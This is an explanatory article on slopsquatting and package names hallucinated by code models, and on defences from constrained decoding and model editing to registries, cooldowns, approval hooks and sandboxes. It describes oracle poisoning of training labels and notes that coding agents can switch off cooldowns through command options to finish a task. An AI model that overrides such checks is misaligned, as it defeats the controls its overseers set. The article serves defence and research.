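The HumanEval result is less informative than it looks, because PackMonitor acts only on install commands and HumanEval's short functions rarely need one. Liu, Liu and colleagues didn't measure whether the packages that replaced the invented ones suited the task. They did check whether the models were avoiding mistakes by naming fewer packages, and most of the totals changed little. CodeLlama's total rose from 1,004 to 1,514, which they don't explain.

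#### How far the guarantee goes

The zero follows from PackMonitor's design, since a name that isn't on the list can't appear in a command it monitors. But a model can still invent a name in an import line, an explanation or a project's requirements file. Liu, Liu and colleagues tested only `pip install` commands in chat answers and left requirements files and coding agents to future work.

The method also needs access to the model's scores at every step. Someone who runs an open model has this access. Customers of a hosted model such as Claude or Gemini generally receive finished text, so the company that runs the model would have to add the restriction. None of the tests involved a hosted model.

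The list also needs regular updates. Churilov counted about 857,000 names on PyPI, so the list used in the PackMonitor tests would now lack at least 150,000 of them. A model restricted to that list couldn't recommend any of the missing packages. Liu, Liu and colleagues suggest refreshing the list regularly, but each update would also add any names attackers had registered since the last one.

In the three-name example, if an attacker registers `car` and the name is added to the list, PackMonitor no longer blocks the line break after it. The line break had a probability of 90% and `t` had 8%, so the model now ends the name at `car` with a probability of 90 ÷ 98, or about 92%. PackMonitor blocked this ending only while `car` was unregistered, when trying to install it would have produced a harmless error.

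PackMonitor could lead a model to a malicious package that the model would not otherwise have chosen. When PackMonitor blocks an invented name, it steers the model to a listed name that starts with the same letters, and a typosquatter may own that name. Nobody appears to have tested how often this happens.

PackMonitor also accepts a custom list, so a company could enter only packages that its staff had reviewed. This would keep both invented names and unreviewed packages out of install commands, but the protection would depend on staff continuing to review packages.

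### Retraining without the damage

Two teams have tried to get the benefits of fine-tuning without the loss of programming ability.

*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes BOUND, a method that changes only a small part of a model. BOUND finds the five groups of parameters that most affect whether the model prefers invented names to real ones, then trains small additions to those groups. The additions take up about 731 kilobytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for a fully retrained model.

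Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained three open models on 50 prompts that often produced invented names, then tested them on several hundred other prompts of the same kind. The average share of hallucinated packages fell from 44.2% to 15.3%, and HumanEval scores changed by less than two percentage points in most cases. These prompts all asked the models to recommend packages. But when the models had to write programs, the rate fell only from 26.2% to 22.8%. The researchers suggest that many invented packages in programs come from wrong import lines, which training on recommendations affects less directly.

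Their comparisons also show that a low rate of invented packages can be misleading. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same 50 prompts, Llama 3.1 8B named no packages, invented or real, when asked for install commands.

#### Adaptive unlearning

Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, go further with a method they call adaptive unlearning. The model produces its own training material in a repeating cycle:

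1. The model answers a prompt several times and lists the packages its code needs. A program looks up each name in a copy of PyPI's index and labels it valid or invented.
2. Training makes the valid names more likely and the invented names less likely. It also holds the rest of the text close to what the model would have written before.
3. The model trains on the same answers many times before it writes new ones. With only one pass over each batch, the hallucination rate stayed at 13.8%. With 14 passes it fell to 4.0%.
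4. When a prompt stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the cycle continues. The new wording has to call for the same packages.

The training program tries to reduce a single number, called the loss:

Loss = 1.00 × (loss on valid names) + 1.25 × (loss on invented names) + 1.00 × (loss on everything else)

The loss falls as valid names become more probable and as invented names become less probable than they were before training. Each token belongs to only one of the three groups, so training never pushes the same token's probability both up and down.

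The last term was essential. With an early version that ignored everything except package names, the model became much worse at programming and sometimes kept writing without stopping.

Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues tracked the probabilities of individual package names for one prompt about web frameworks. Two invented names that the model had favoured fell almost to zero, while `uvicorn`, a real web server package, rose from near zero to near certainty. The model had learned both to avoid the invented names and to write a real one instead.

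The hallucination rate of a DeepSeek Coder model with 7 billion parameters fell from 21.2% to 2.6%, and its average score on four programming tests rose slightly, from 67.0% to 68.6%. The hallucination rate of a version with 16 billion parameters fell from 27.8% to 6.1%, but its programming score also fell, from 77.4% to 73.2%. The larger model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the team suspects that this made the training less precise, but they didn't test this.

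These are much better tradeoffs than the one DeepSeek made in 2024, but the evidence is narrow. The team trained the models on 20 prompts and tested them on 40 others, two rewordings of each training prompt. The test shows that the improvement holds when the wording changes, but it provides little evidence about new subjects. BOUND's test was harder in this respect, which may partly explain its smaller improvement.

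Both methods require access to the model's parameters, so for most commercial models only the developer could use them. The Spracklen team didn't have the computing budget to retrain all the parameters of a leading model. The newer models in Churilov's study already had low rates of invented package names without such training, and it isn't known how much further either method would lower them.

If a developer applied one of these methods to a leading model, it might make sense to start with the names in Churilov's universal set, which came up far more often than the others. Suppressing them could remove a large share of the mistakes, provided the model didn't invent other names instead.

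### When the registry gives the wrong answer

Adaptive unlearning checks PyPI to determine which package names are real. If an attacker registers an invented name before training starts, the program labels it valid, and training then makes the model more likely to recommend the attacker's package. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues call this "oracle poisoning", where an oracle is the source a training program checks for the right answer. The training cycle would not reveal the problem, because a malicious registration looks the same as a legitimate one.

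The 2024 experiments had the same weakness. Spracklen and colleagues rejected filtering a model's answers against a list of all registered packages, because an attacker could add a name to the list by publishing a package. But they used a similar list to choose the answers for fine-tuning. Their retrieval method was safer because it drew on the 20,000 most popular packages, which would rarely include a new malicious one.

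Poisoned training could also do more lasting harm than a poisoned list. Once PyPI removes a malicious package, the next update to PackMonitor's list would block the name again. A model that had learned to recommend the name would keep doing so until someone retrained it.

Poisoning would affect few labels now, since strangers had registered only about 1% of the invented names that Churilov checked. But an attacker would presumably choose names that models invent often, which are also the names most likely to come up in training.

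Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues recommend using a copy of the registry that someone has audited for such packages. Liu, Zhao and colleagues counted a package as valid only if it had a release dated before the model's training data ended. This is a simpler safeguard, although they don't present it as one. An attacker who learns an invented name from a model's answers can register it only after that date, so the name would still count as invented. The rule fails if an older model had already led an attacker to the same name. It also counts genuine newer packages as inventions, so a model trained with it learns to avoid them.

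### A real package can still be the wrong one

Even if a registry contains no malicious packages, a package that exists may be useless for the task. Djire and colleagues compared the models' recommendations with the ten real packages whose descriptions best matched each task. On average, only about 15% of the recommended packages were among the ten. This measure is rough, because a package outside the ten can still be useful, but far more of the recommended packages existed than were among the ten.

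Better training could help a model choose more suitable packages. Training it to choose safe ones is harder, because a package can become unsafe after training ends. When attackers published malicious releases of litellm in the spring of 2026, the package's name was still real, so knowing every name on PyPI would not have helped a model avoid it. Catching such a release requires examining the package itself at installation. *YUL* (2026) describes one system in which the software around a coding agent checks packages, whatever the model has written.

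## Which checks stop a bad package before it runs?

A company gets the strongest protection if its coding agents can install only packages that staff have approved, but staff have to keep reviewing packages. An existence check, which looks up whether a name is in the registry, takes much less work but fails once an attacker has registered the name. The other controls stop some bad packages, delay others or limit the damage, and researchers have tested few of them against slopsquatting.

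### Existence checks

If nobody has registered a package name, checking whether it exists in the registry returns a 404 error. Rubino's test of ten models suggests that this check stops nearly all unregistered names. Once an attacker has registered a name, the check only confirms that the package exists.

A name can also belong to a harmless package that has nothing to do with the task. Tim Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting: checking that the package exists is not a defence*, looked up four names from *Names Can Hurt* on PyPI on September 2 and found that all four existed.

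| Name | What PyPI has under that name | Package the user probably wanted |
|---|---|---|
| tabula | A formatter for text tables, last updated in November 2012 | tabula-py, which reads tables in PDF files |
| haystack | A tool for searching a program's memory, last updated in July 2017 | haystack-ai, for building applications on language models |
| faiss | A single release from April 2019 | faiss-cpu |
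| pil | Six old releases | Pillow |

The four examples show that an existence check can't tell the right package from the wrong one. The four-out-of-four result can't be used as a failure rate, because the paper had listed these names as already being on PyPI.

Schipper also found that the lookup can reject a legitimate name. In August 2026, Schipper's agents had proposed 121 install commands, which named 34 different packages. Only one name failed the lookup, and it was a program that Schipper had written and never published. This data comes from one developer's laptop, but any company with private packages can expect the same kind of false alarm. An early version of Schipper's script had also mistaken ordinary words in the agents' prose for package names, and the lookup approved them because packages called `installation` and `both` exist.

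### Judging a package by its metadata

Registries also publish metadata about each package, such as its release dates, its author and a link to its source code. A detector can use this information to look for suspicious packages in a registry.

Raj and Sahu built such a detector for small models that people run on their own computers. It works in four steps:

1. A program collects package names from the import lines and install commands in the model's code.
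2. It looks up each name on PyPI. If the name is missing, it checks a list of 24 well-known import names, such as `cv2` for the package opencv-python, before flagging it.
3. If the name exists, a classifier, which is a program trained on labelled examples, scores ten features of the name and metadata.
4. If the detector flags anything, the model tries again. If that fails too, a larger model takes over.

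On 300 prompts, Llama 3.1 8B wrote code with no flagged names 186 times on the first attempt and another 28 times on the second. The larger Llama 3.3 70B did so for 14 more, so 228 runs (76%) ended without a flagged name. However, the detector itself decided which runs were clean, so any run with a bad package it missed would have counted as a success.

The detector raised 179 flags, 90 of them for names already on PyPI. Raj and Sahu conclude that an existence check would have missed half of the hallucinations. An existence check does miss registered names, but the figure of one half is doubtful. `pil` accounts for 36 of the 90 flags, and `import PIL` is the correct way to use Pillow. Five other flagged names (`faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`) are also the import names of real packages. These six names account for 54 of the 90 flags, and many of those 54 may have come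 from correct code.

The list of import names didn't prevent these false alarms, because the program checks it only when PyPI has no package of that name. Raj and Sahu chose this order for security. If being on the list were enough to clear a registered package, an attacker could register a common import name and the package would pass the check.

Two features, the number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link, supplied 82% of the classifier's signal. A rule that flagged a package only if it had no listed maintainers and no GitHub link did as well as the classifier. An attacker can easily add a GitHub link, and Raj and Sahu didn't test whether that would fool the detector. They also warn that the detector would flag genuine new packages for months, and that PyPI's public data usually leaves out the number of maintainers.

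#### A detector that gives probabilities

Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, describe a detector that gives each warning a probability instead of a simple yes or no. "Bayesian" means that it starts with an assumed probability and revises it as evidence comes in. Each rule starts with two numbers, *a* and *b*, which act like past alarms that turned out to be right and wrong:

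Probability = (*a* + confirmed alarms) ÷ (*a* + *b* + confirmed alarms + false alarms)

One rule flags packages that are new to PyPI and name no author. It starts with *a* = 3 and *b* = 7, a probability of 30%. After 20 false alarms and no confirmed warnings, the probability would fall to 3 ÷ 30, or 10%. The rule for names missing from PyPI starts at 98 and 2, because a missing name is much stronger evidence. Twenty false alarms would lower its probability only from 98% to 82%. A team could block anything above 90% and send warnings above 20% to a person.

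The test used 1,734 pieces of Python code that six models wrote in response to 289 prompts. Of the prompts, 189 were ordinary programming tasks and 100 asked for obscure or invented libraries. In 244 of the pieces, at least one package was not on PyPI.

| Detector | Flags | Correct flags | Precision (share of flags that were correct) | Recall (share of the 244 cases found) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
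| Registry lookup only | 225 | 215 | 95.6% | 88.1% |
| Registry lookup and metadata | 235 | 215 | 91.5% | 88.1% |

Adding metadata produced ten more flags but found no more hallucinations. All ten flags came from two real packages that the prompts had asked for by name, so the models hadn't invented them. The researchers don't say either package is malicious.

The test couldn't have shown a benefit from metadata, because Hillah and colleagues used PyPI lookups to decide the right answers. Flagging a package that was on PyPI would have counted as a mistake even if the package contained malware. They also set the starting numbers for the metadata rules by judgement. These are all 40% or less, so a team that blocked only warnings above 50% would get no extra protection from the rules at first.

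In Hillah and colleagues' tests, none of the models invented a package in 1,134 pieces of code for ordinary tasks. Churilov found an invented name in 2% to 3% of responses, but Hillah and colleagues' tasks relied more on well-known libraries. If invented names are this rare in a team's work, most alarms from even a fairly accurate metadata check will be false, which is a reason to use the check to request a review rather than to block packages automatically.

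### Settings in the package manager

#### Lockfiles

A lockfile records the exact version of every package in a project, including dependencies. When Willison (2026) used pip to lock two tools, Datasette and LLM, the file was 519 lines long. Package managers keep installing the recorded versions until someone asks for an upgrade.

A lockfile helps when a package changes after a project starts using it, because it keeps the project on the recorded version. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep in which a script in an agent skill required a package without specifying a version. When someone reviewed the skill, the package was harmless or didn't exist. The attacker could then publish a malicious version, which the Python package manager uv would fetch the next time the script ran, even though the skill hadn't changed. A lockfile would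 have kept the reviewed version. If the package didn't exist yet, uv couldn't have produced a lockfile, which would have revealed the problem. But a lockfile doesn't check whether a package is safe, so if an agent adds an attacker's package, the lockfile records it and colleagues' machines install it too.

Even making a lockfile can run a package's code. To list a package's dependencies, uv reads its metadata, but a package that offers only source code may not provide the metadata in advance. Astral's *Resolution* explains that uv then has to run the package's build program. A developer who only wants to see which versions uv would choose could therefore run an attacker's code. Developers can tell pip to accept only ready-made wheels, but then they can't install packages that don't offer one.

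#### Cooldowns

A cooldown makes the package manager reject versions published less than a set time ago. A brand-new package has no version old enough, so the installation fails.

Cooldowns were originally meant to protect projects from withdrawn package versions, not malware. The update tool Renovate added one in 2019 because npm let authors withdraw a version within 72 hours, which could break projects that had already adopted it. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) attributes the much larger wave of cooldown features in 2025 and 2026 to attacks on packages.

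pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* gives a default of 24 hours, which Robert dates to version 11 in April 2026. npm added a similar option in February 2026 but leaves it off unless someone sets it. pip and uv have options too, and pipx's *Dependency cooldown* describes one setting that works with either. Since version 26.2, pip also applies the cooldown when it installs from a lockfile, according to pip's *Announcement*.

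The case for cooldowns is that scanners and researchers usually find malware quickly, so a developer who waits a day before installing a new release benefits from their work. Larson, who coined the word "slopsquatting", writes in *pip v26.1 adds support for “Relative Dependency Cooldowns”* that the registry removes the vast majority of malicious uploads within hours.

But this evidence covers only malware that someone has found. Slopsquatters have to wait for victims anyway, so a delay of a day or a week makes little difference to them if nobody notices the package. Because the cooldown applies to each new version, it gives some protection against an attacker who publishes a harmless package first and adds malware later, but none against malware that has gone undetected for months.

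Cooldowns also delay security fixes. If a fix is still within the cooldown, npm's automatic repair command keeps the vulnerable version and reports an error, according to npm's *Config*. A team can exempt particular packages, which is safer than switching off the cooldown for everything. Platform One's *How to Mitigate Risk Associated With Node.js Dependencies*, guidance from a US military software team, recommends a one-day cooldown.

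#### Blocked install scripts

Blocking install scripts would have hindered most older malware. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes a scanner that found 219 malicious packages on PyPI between March and June 2024. Of these, 94.4% attacked during installation and 4.2% when a program imported them. Refusing source distributions on PyPI is the equivalent of blocking install scripts on npm.

Those figures describe attackers who had little reason to avoid install scripts. A slopsquatter can run code on import instead, as the Flooding Dropper attacker did. Blocking scripts still gives a team some time to scan a package or notice a mistake before a program imports it.

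npm 12 also blocks a less obvious route, in which a package with no install script includes a small file that makes npm compile native code. Socket reports that attackers were already using this to get past scanners. The new version also refuses packages from code repositories and other web addresses unless the developer allows them, as GitHub explains, which makes it harder for a dependency to bypass the registry.

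The main drawback of blocking install scripts is that some genuine packages need them. npm 12 skips an unapproved script with a warning and finishes the installation, so the program may fail later because a component is missing, according to ApostropheCMS's *npm v12 install scripts*. pnpm stops with an error instead, which interrupts the developer sooner but makes the cause easier to find. By default, npm limits a developer's approval of a script to that version of the package, so a later malicious version would need new approval to run its scripts.

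### Controls an agent can't switch off

An agent that writes its own commands can often override these settings. In npm, command options override the project's settings file, so an agent can turn off the cooldown for a single installation. pipx also accepts a cooldown of zero as a command option. An agent whose installation fails might do this to finish its task, without any instruction from an attacker. How often agents do this is unknown, but a company can guard against it by enforcing its rules outside the agent.

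#### Approved lists and private registries

A company can run a private registry that holds only packages its staff have reviewed, and block access to the public one. An approved list was the only defence that kept out every invented name in Hsu and colleagues' tests. Such a list also protects against unrelated packages if reviewers consider what each package is for. Reviewers can still approve a bad package, and anyone who requests a new one has to wait for the review.

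A private registry that passes unknown names on to the public one loses this protection and may allow dependency confusion. Nesbitt describes how slopsquatting and dependency confusion could combine. A model might suggest a company's private package name, perhaps because it learned the name from leaked code. An attacker who had registered that name publicly could then reach the company's developers. Nesbitt calls this speculative and knows of no real case. Companies can reduce the risk by putting their packages in a scope they own and setting which registry the package manager uses for that scope.

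#### Malware-screening proxies

A screening proxy is a server between the package manager and the registry. It blocks packages that are on a malware list or that a scanner flags as suspicious. It requires less work from staff than an approved list because developers can install any package that passes.

Scanning can be fast enough to check a package before it runs. The scanner in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* took 34 seconds per package on average, and PyPI confirmed and removed all 219 packages the scanner reported. That shows there were few false alarms among the reports, but not how much malware the scanner missed. A screening proxy also won't stop a harmless package that does the wrong job.

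The same study found more than 4,500 malicious packages on major mirrors of PyPI. Mirrors and company caches can keep a package after the registry deletes it, so a proxy should check its stored copies against current malware lists too.

#### Approval hooks

Some coding agents, including Claude Code, let a team run its own program before each command. This program, called a hook, can block the command or ask a person to approve it. A hook could reject any package that isn't on an approved list or is less than a week old.

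A hook that searches only for `pip install` will miss installations that run inside a script or come from a project's list of packages. A proxy is harder to bypass because every download passes through it, as long as the network offers no other route.

If the hook asks a person, the request should show more than the package's name. Aikido advises developers to check who published a package, and the description and latest release date would also help. Anyone who saw that `tabula` was last updated in 2012 would probably look more closely.

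#### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a container or a temporary virtual machine, in which an agent can run code without reaching the rest of the computer. Park recommends using a sandbox to install packages that an agent suggests, limiting the sandbox's network access to approved addresses, recording what happens inside it and resetting it after each run.

The sandbox should also contain only the passwords and access keys the task needs, so that malware missed by every other check has fewer to steal. Restricting the sandbox's network access makes it harder for the malware to send out anything it does find.

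A sandbox's protection ends when the agent's work leaves it. If the project's list of packages includes the attacker's package, a colleague's laptop or the company's server will install it later, probably with more access than the sandbox allowed. So someone needs to review new packages before accepting the agent's changes.

### How the controls compare

In the table, "tested" marks results from an experiment or a check of real packages. The other cells are inferences from how each control works.

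| Control | Name is unregistered | Attacker registered it yesterday | Attacker registered it months ago | Real but unrelated package | Malware already removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence check | Stops it (tested) | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it (tested) | Stops it if the name is gone |
| Metadata check | Stops it | May flag it | May flag it, but the attacker has had time to build a history | Flags some (tested) | May flag a leftover placeholder |
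| Lockfile | Can't lock it | Records it | Records it | Records it | Fails to install it, unless a mirror has a copy |
| Approved list or private registry | Stops it (tested) | Stops it unless staff approve it | Stops it unless staff approve it | Stops it unless staff approve it | Stops it if staff delete stored copies |
| Cooldown | Adds nothing | Stops it if the cooldown is long enough | Misses it | Misses it | Adds nothing |
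| Blocked install scripts | Adds nothing | Delays code until import | Delays code until import | Adds little | Delays code in stored copies |
| Malware-screening proxy | Adds nothing | Catches some (tested) | Catches it if a scanner or list recognises it | Misses it | Can block stored copies |
| Approval hook | Can stop it | Can stop it with an age rule | Needs a list or an alert person | Needs a list or an alert person | Can check a malware list |
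| Sandbox | Adds nothing | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Doesn't correct the choice | Limits damage from stored copies |

"Adds nothing" in the first column means that the installation would fail anyway.

Only five of the 45 cells rest on a test. The evidence for those five comes from Rubino's registry lookups, Schipper's four names, Raj and Sahu's classifier, Hsu and colleagues' approved list, and the scanner that found 219 malicious packages. The scanner's result is indirect because the researchers ran it on new PyPI uploads, not as a company's proxy. None of these tests used malware that an attacker had registered under a name known to come from a model.

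The two attacker columns differ mainly because of the cooldown. A package published yesterday can already be 30 hours old, which is enough to get past pnpm's default 24-hour cooldown. A seven-day cooldown would still stop it.

Some new controls protect users of established packages but do little against slopsquatting. For example, pnpm can refuse a version with weaker evidence of origin than earlier releases had. This may reveal that someone has taken over a maintainer's account, but a slopsquatter's new package has no earlier releases to compare it with.

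### What registries can do

Registries can protect everyone, including people who have never heard of slopsquatting, by prohibiting names that models often invent. Because the names in Churilov's universal set account for so many of the mistakes, even a short list could have a large effect. The registry would have to update the list as models changed, and some developers would lose names they wanted for real projects.

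Registries can also block the reuse of a package's name after removing it as malware, as npm does with its placeholders. This seems an easy choice, because models keep suggesting some of these names. If PyPI always blocked them, no second attacker could claim one, and PyPI could still release a name to a rightful owner who asked for it.

Stricter similarity rules would be less effective because many invented names don't closely resemble any real package. A rule broad enough to catch them would also block a huge number of legitimate names.

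#### Using failed requests

A registry could also search its records of requests for packages that don't exist to find names to protect, an idea Nesbitt and Larson have discussed. Names that many people request are most worth protecting. These records would show what people and agents try to install, whereas researchers who question models see only the answers to the prompts they chose.

An attacker with the same records would know exactly which names to register. The records could also expose companies' private package names, because a badly configured package manager may look them up in the public registry. Nesbitt has heard people call the records "toxic waste" for this reason.

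The registry's security staff seem the right people to see the names in failed requests, and they can prohibit a name without publishing it. They could give outside researchers totals, such as the number of failed requests per month, without the names. A company could safely receive the failed requests for names in a scope it has proved it owns. Other organisations that handle requests, such as mirrors, may hold similar records and would need to protect them too.

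Staff would still have to interpret the records. Frequent failed requests for a name might come from typing errors, a private package or one build server that repeats the same mistake every hour. Someone could also send thousands of false requests to get the registry to block a name that a competitor wanted. Counting separate sources instead of total requests would help with both the build server and the false requests.

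### Balancing security and developers' time

A one-day cooldown and blocked install scripts disrupt most projects very little, because few tasks need a version released that morning and few packages need to run a script during installation. A longer cooldown gives scanners more time but leaves known flaws unpatched for longer, so a team that chooses a week should have a quick way to approve urgent fixes.

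Human review takes much more effort, especially with many agents. If an agent asks permission for every command, people will soon approve the requests without reading them. A company could instead require approval only when an agent adds a package that the company has never used. This should cover slopsquatting, because the attacker's package will be new to the company the first time an agent asks for it. Schipper's logs show 121 install commands in a month. This rule would have required at most 34 decisions, and fewer if Schipper had already used some of the packages.
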